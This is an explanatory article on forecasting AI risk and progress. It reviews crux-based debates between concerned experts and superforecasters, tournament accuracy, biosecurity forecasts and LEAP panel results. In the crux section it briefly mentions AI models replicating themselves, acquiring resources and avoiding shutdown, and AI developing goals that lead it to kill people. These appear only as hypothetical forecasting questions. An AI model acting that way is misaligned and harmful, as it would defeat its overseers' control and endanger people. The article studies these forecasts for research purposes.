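The concerned participants and the sceptics had listened to each other. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written about itself. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone, and the sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought nobody could reliably control what a powerful AI would want. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

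### What is a crux worth?

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes and turned 37 into forecasting questions, all but one about events by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "yes".

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and if it does, she will raise her forecast to 28%. Her forecast after a "no", *x*, follows from these numbers, because her two possible forecasts must average out to her present one:

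0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × *x* = 20%, so *x* = 15.7%

The organisers measured each change on a logarithmic scale, on which a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than one from 15% to 18%. If the old probability is *q* and the new one is *p*, the size of the change is

*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

With logarithms to base 10, this comes to 0.00797 for a "yes" and 0.00267 for a "no". The value of the crux is the average, weighted by how likely Alice thinks each answer is:

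0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.217 to her. The crux is worth about 2% of that, which makes it one of the concerned group's better cruxes.

When a forecast is very low, any crux is unlikely to raise it much. Someone at 0.1% would contradict herself if she saw more than a 10% chance of later moving above 1%, because those cases alone would bring her average future forecast above 0.1%.

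Two opponents have an ideal crux when they disagree about the answer to a question but agree on what they would forecast given each answer. Suppose both would put the chance of catastrophe at 90% if AI transforms the economy by 2030, and below 1% if it doesn't. If one gives that transformation a 1% chance and the other 44%, they will agree almost completely by 2030. The participants found no crux close to this ideal.

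### How much the best cruxes explained

The strongest crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being deactivated outside a laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. The table shows the forecasts of a typical pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael.

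| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a "yes" a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the organisers combined into about 22%. Weighting the gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than now. (The organisers put the reduction at 5.35%, or 1.2 points, using their logarithmic measure.)

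A "yes" would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The gap would narrow only if METR found nothing over those years, which would reassure Yael. Yael puts the chance of a "yes" at 31.5%, so she should expect the gap to stay exactly the same on average. The expected narrowing comes entirely from giving some weight to Blake's lower estimate.

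Other cruxes showed whom people trusted. The sceptics' most informative question about events by 2030 was whether superforecasters would become more worried. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic wouldn't have changed her forecast in response to those researchers, so this question was likely to widen the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues think people were treating a change of mind among their peers as a sign that something important had happened, rather than planning to follow the crowd.

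Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. Neither group's median member would have changed their forecast if US economic growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, or if the government required tests of AI systems before release. The median member of the concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them more worried, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference.

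### What remained

Much of the remaining disagreement was about speed. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics.

The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very poor within the next thousand years. These figures are closer partly because they cover many more outcomes. The groups still disagreed about whether advanced AI would tend to develop goals that led it to kill people. The sceptics thought this was possible but saw no strong reason to expect it.

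### Have any of the cruxes resolved?

One crux, whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030, has probably been met. The Riemann hypothesis, which was on the list, was proved with AI in November 2026. For a formal "yes", a panel has to agree that prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of the solution. The sceptics had given the crux a 20% chance of being met, and the concerned group 10%.

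It was a weak crux, though. The median forecasts of catastrophe after a "yes" were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics, the same as the two groups' forecasts at the end of the study. The METR question stays open until the end of 2030 unless an evaluator reaches a positive finding sooner.

The study's forecasts stop in May 2023, so they can't show whether anyone has updated since. There are reasons to doubt that people will update as they said they would. One question was about two successive AI disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe if the answer was "yes" was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour. A "yes" therefore raised their forecast in the first case and lowered it in the second. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would barely change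 their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts that spring because of the political response.

### Why didn't they converge?

Too little time is the weakest explanation for the lack of convergence. It fits the tournament, which had 59 questions and high dropout, but even the most active participants there rarely changed their forecasts, and dozens of hours of moderated debate changed little in the later study. The later study was an imperfect test because the organisers paid people by the hour, not for accuracy or persuasion, and the concerned group put in less than half as much time as the sceptics. A better test would randomly assign pairs to 20 or 200 hours and pay some of them for accurate forecasts of the cruxes. If the pairs with more time or better incentives converged more, this explanation would look much stronger.

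Different background views of how the world changes fit the results better. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that many things must go wrong before humanity dies out. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that disappeared after humans arrived, and of how many things must go *right*. Both kinds of reasoning can seem careful. Five steps that each have a 25% chance of happening give about a 0.1% chance of disaster, while five safeguards that each have a 95% chance of working leave a 23% chance of disaster. (The numbers are invented, but they come out close to the two groups' starting medians.)

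The tournament provides some support for this reading. People who estimated higher risks from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from nuclear weapons and disease, as one would expect if they differed in general outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall, so short-term results haven't shown which outlook is better. The evidence would be stronger if the same people divided the same way over technologies in which they had no stake.

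Bias is harder to assess because the later study didn't measure what people hoped for. Both sides had professional commitments, since many superforecasters made their reputations by trusting base rates and some of the concerned participants had made AI safety their career. The tournament's organisers found that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others would be about the long run. The organisers suspect that people look harder for confirming evidence when nobody will soon prove them wrong. But someone who sincerely thinks the danger lies decades away would also give extreme forecasts only for the long run.

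Andrew Little showed that bias and different starting assumptions can lead to identical beliefs. The recorded cruxes can help tell the two causes apart, because participants have already said how far each answer should move their forecasts. A biased sceptic would find reasons to dismiss a positive METR finding that he had said would multiply his forecast by ten, and a biased concerned participant would stay just as worried if 2030 passed without such a finding. People who merely started from different views would make unwelcome updates as readily as welcome ones. The cruxes must be worded precisely, because a sceptic could otherwise fairly object that the AI had met the criteria only in some harmless, technical sense.

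## Have these methods made forecasts of AI more accurate?

The 2022 tournament changed few minds, but it produced a large set of forecasts for specific dates, and anyone can now score some of them. These forecasts and a few later surveys provide most of the evidence on how well people forecast AI, and they suggest that taking the median of many forecasts improves accuracy. There is almost no direct evidence on calibration training, structured discussion or debate between opponents, because nobody seems to have run a randomized trial of any of these methods on questions about AI.

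### The first 38 answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by September 2025. (The 172 are apparently the parts of the 59 main questions, counted separately.) Four of the 38 concerned AI milestones. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to AI doing as well as it did.

| Milestone | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
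|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY: questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes have low figures like these, but over many questions, the chance she gives to a result at least as good as the real one should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. All four of the superforecasters' figures were about 20% or lower. A calibrated forecaster would get four figures this low about 0.2% of the time if the questions were independent (0.201⁴), and about 20% of the time if the four results always rose and fell together. Improvements in language models drove all four results, so the probability is somewhere between these two. The superforecasters'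 forecasts were probably too low, but this is weaker evidence of that than four independent misses would be.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology and overestimated its progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

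Wishful thinking could explain the errors about green technology, since most people would like clean fuel to be cheap. It explains the AI results less well. If fear of AI made people predict later progress, the more worried group should have given lower probabilities. But the experts were more worried than the superforecasters and gave higher probabilities.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly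 on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a great deal, so its overall success is no reason to use it for AI.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual. That improvement is the best evidence in the record for any of the methods, although it comes from all 38 questions and not from the AI questions alone. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend. Taking the median could do little to improve the AI forecasts, because most participants expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

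The organisers had also hoped to learn whose forecasts of long-term risks to trust. But they found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### Steinhardt's contests

Forecasters had already badly underestimated AI's score on MATH. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews the second round. In the first round, professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind had predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH, but the actual score was 50.3%.

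That result came out on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the developers had published one day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters clearly hadn't foreseen such a jump, but the size of their recorded error depended on the publication date. They also underestimated progress on MMLU in the first round, and somewhat overestimated progress at recognising deliberately altered images.

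In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and his reasons for them. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither should have surprised him much. He judged that the crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again put almost no probability on the MMLU score that AI reached.

Steinhardt ranked himself and Metaculus above the tournament's AI experts, and the experts above its superforecasters. The ranking was provisional because the tournament had asked about 2024, not 2023, so he had to compare its forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile. The probabilities the institute later published suggest that the score ended up just below that percentile.

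His review contains some evidence about methods. The year before, he had thought experts were even worse than the professional forecasters, based on informal hallway conversations. When experts had to give numbers, with a small reward for accuracy, they did rather well. He suspects that effort partly explains the difference, though experts who volunteer to register forecasts may also be better at forecasting.

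Calibration practice may have helped too. Steinhardt's median forecast for the MATH score in 2024 was 80.7%, almost the same as the experts' 80%, but he set his 95th percentile at 97.5%, while they set theirs at 95%. Metaculus gave a 7% chance that the score would exceed his 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed theirs. He attributes the difference to having practised calibration more than they had. This is weak evidence because it compares one forecaster with one group on one question.

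Knowing more recent news could explain much of the experts' advantage over the superforecasters. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters set their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, around the time a system called Minerva reached 50%. They raised their forecasts a lot in the later stage. Steinhardt notes that the experts may have done better at first simply because they heard about Minerva in time.

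### Too low on a biology test, too high in the laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Most participants thought it would take until after 2030 for AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

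Forecasters were too optimistic about a related practical question. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 forecasters expected before the results were known. The table gives the share of novices who would complete all three tasks.

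| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages represent only about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI. It would almost certainly have detected a success rate of 27%, however. Superforecasters came closest and virologists did worst, although Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups are uncertain.

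The two biology studies also allow a rough check on whether people change their forecasts as they say they will. In the first, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the written test. AI then matched them, but the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed afterwards again gave a median of 0.3%. These were different people, some of them may not have heard about o3's result, and their survey defined an epidemic slightly more broadly. Still, if experts generally had updated as the first group said they would, the later figure should have been nearer 1.5%.

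The later group did respond to the laboratory trial. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell to 0.2%.

### Early results from the expert panel

The most recent public tally of results from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares several forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Todd, one of the panellists, has a stake in the conclusion because he argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he also lists his own misses. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

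| Measure | Forecast | For | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard): difficult programming problems | 14% (experts) | 2026 | 33% soon after the survey |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 75% (experts) | 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours (experts) | End of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
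| Share of work assisted by AI | 4% (most panellists) | End of 2025 | 5.7% |

The programming result looks like the clearest failure, though a reader pointed out that it came from only 15 problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert didn't expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it shortly after the survey closed in December 2025, by solving five problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three.

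With so few problems, luck matters. If GPT-5.2's true success rate had been 14%, it would still have solved five or more about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best score of any system, which makes a lucky high score more likely. But careful forecasters should have allowed for that. Todd also reports that the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025, which luck can't plausibly explain.

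The forecast of the share of work assisted by AI is less clearly wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) discloses that respondents saw a starting figure of 2%. A later version of the source for that figure put it between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who answered 4% was therefore expecting the share to double. If the share started at 4.1%, it grew by only about 40%, so these forecasters overestimated its growth while underestimating its level. The AI 2025 survey had a similar problem with its revenue question.

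The experts' forecast of task length seems to match a trend line that no longer fit the data. Task length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Doubling every seven months, the rate since 2019 on METR's best-known measure, would take it to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, exactly the experts' median. Doubling every four months would take it to 6.4 hours. Todd had forecast 6 hours. He says his earlier forecasts were too low because he often chose a figure halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024.

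### Sixty per cent by 2040

The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was proved with AI in November 2026. Few people had expected such a result so soon, though Todd reports that AI had solved another of the problems that September. He also reports that in December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd himself estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

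LEAP asked 277 experts a similar question in August and September 2025 (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%.

A forecast of 60% for something that happened is not bad. It earns a Brier score of 0.16. But the long deadline hides how surprised the median expert should have been. If she thought the event was equally likely in any year until it happened, a 60% chance over about 15.3 years implies the following chance for the first 1.2 years:

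1 − 0.4^(1.2/15.3) = 0.07, or 7%

Even an expert who gave 81% would have given only about 12% for 2026. If she thought, reasonably, that the chance would rise over time, her figure for 2026 would have been lower still. To measure this kind of surprise, organisers need to ask about several deadlines, including near ones.

### Fast progress gets its results first

Every row in the table above except the one on work was tallied before its deadline, which makes forecasters look too cautious. When someone predicts that AI will score 50% on a test by the end of 2026, a score of 60% in July is enough to show that the forecast was too low, but after a score of 40% we can't yet tell whether it was too high, because five months remain. An early tally therefore includes many of the forecasts that were too low and few of those that were too high.

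This can't explain everything, because AI passed the experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2030 more than three years early, and later results can't change that. But a fair assessment of the panel's accuracy has to wait until the deadlines pass and cover every question the panel answered, including the less dramatic ones. Todd says that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

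### Why there is no single correction for hype

Rail planners can correct their budgets with a fixed uplift, but no similar correction would work for AI, because some forecasts have been too low and others too high. Raising all AI forecasts because those for the olympiad were too low would have worsened the median forecast of 27% in the laboratory trial, which was already five times too high. Outside experts also expected AI to save time in the trial of experienced programmers, but it made their work take longer.

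The AI 2025 survey's median forecasts were close to the results on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue. That is nearly the opposite of underestimating AI on tests and overestimating it in practical use. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress and underestimated revenue. By July 2026 the AI Futures Project put progress on the scenario's measurable predictions at about 75% of the predicted pace, up from an earlier estimate of 65%. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

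Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. He estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Few people have a larger financial stake in AI progress, so the small size of their error counts against dismissing a forecast because of who made it. But optimistic forecasters look accurate whenever progress is fast, and the leaders' statements are often vague, which makes them easier to count as nearly right.

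### Have the panellists changed their minds?

The Forecasting Research Institute has repeated one of LEAP's long-range questions, about how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. The forecaster Nate Silver devised this scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who replied both in the summer of 2025 and in April or May 2026.

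| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters in this comparison, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than one and 11% went down by more than one. The increases and decreases partly cancel out in the average. The forecasters may have changed their answers too little after a year in which AI kept exceeding the panel's forecasts. But the small change may also be reasonable, since a high benchmark score doesn't mean that AI will change society as much as electricity did.

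The same survey included a question about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree it exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The question was new, so the answers can't show how much anyone's forecast had changed.

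Other surveys suggest larger shifts, although they compare different groups of people. Sarma and colleagues point out that, between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the one for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

LEAP's panellists also gave their dates before AI's main successes in mathematics. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. But experts who have dramatically changed their minds are more newsworthy than those who haven't, so the report is a poor guide to what the typical expert now believes. Asking LEAP's panellists the AGI question again would be a much better guide.

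### Did caution become a bias?

Superforecasters may have brought a habit of expecting little change from geopolitics. In the 2022 tournament, they expected less change than the experts did on all four AI milestones and on both green technologies. They also expected less than the virologists did in the laboratory trial. Their caution made them less accurate about the AI milestones and more accurate about the rest. A general habit would produce this pattern, and it is a more likely explanation than special insight into hydrogen or laboratory work.

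Their forecasts of spending fit the same pattern. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI. The superforecasters expected spending on training the largest AI systems to grow by between 6% and 11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Over eight years, spending would slightly more than double at 11% and grow about tenfold at 34%. The tournament's experts were nearly as cautious as the superforecasters and expected growth of about 6% to 20% a year. Epoch AI's figures were also estimates.

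Caution probably doesn't fully explain the superforecasters' low forecasts. Those who hadn't heard of Minerva would have forecast too low a score on MATH regardless of their habits. LEAP's superforecasters also no longer look especially cautious. They moved further than the experts on the Richter scale and now expect AGI slightly sooner. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. If they brought a bias from geopolitics, they seem to have corrected much of it within a few years, perhaps because they are used to seeing their scores.

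The institute could use its existing data to test whether the superforecasters were habitually cautious or lacked information about AI. If they were habitually cautious, those who expected the least from hydrogen and carbon capture should also have expected the least from AI. If they lacked information, those who followed AI closely should have forecast about as accurately as the experts.

### How little four milestones can prove

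Even a perfect analysis would run into the shortage of separate questions. Suppose every pair of *n* questions has errors with the same correlation, *ρ*. Their average is then only as informative as this number of independent questions:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Four AI milestones with a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent questions. Adding more benchmarks would barely help, since at that correlation even a hundred questions provide less evidence than two independent ones. Only questions on less closely related subjects would add much.

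A good forecasting record on other subjects doesn't show that forecasts of AI are accurate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the areas that matter most.

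The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he hasn't, the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.0001 and the experts' 0.0081, a difference too small to show which group forecasts better. If he has, both groups will have been badly wrong, with scores of 0.98 and 0.83.
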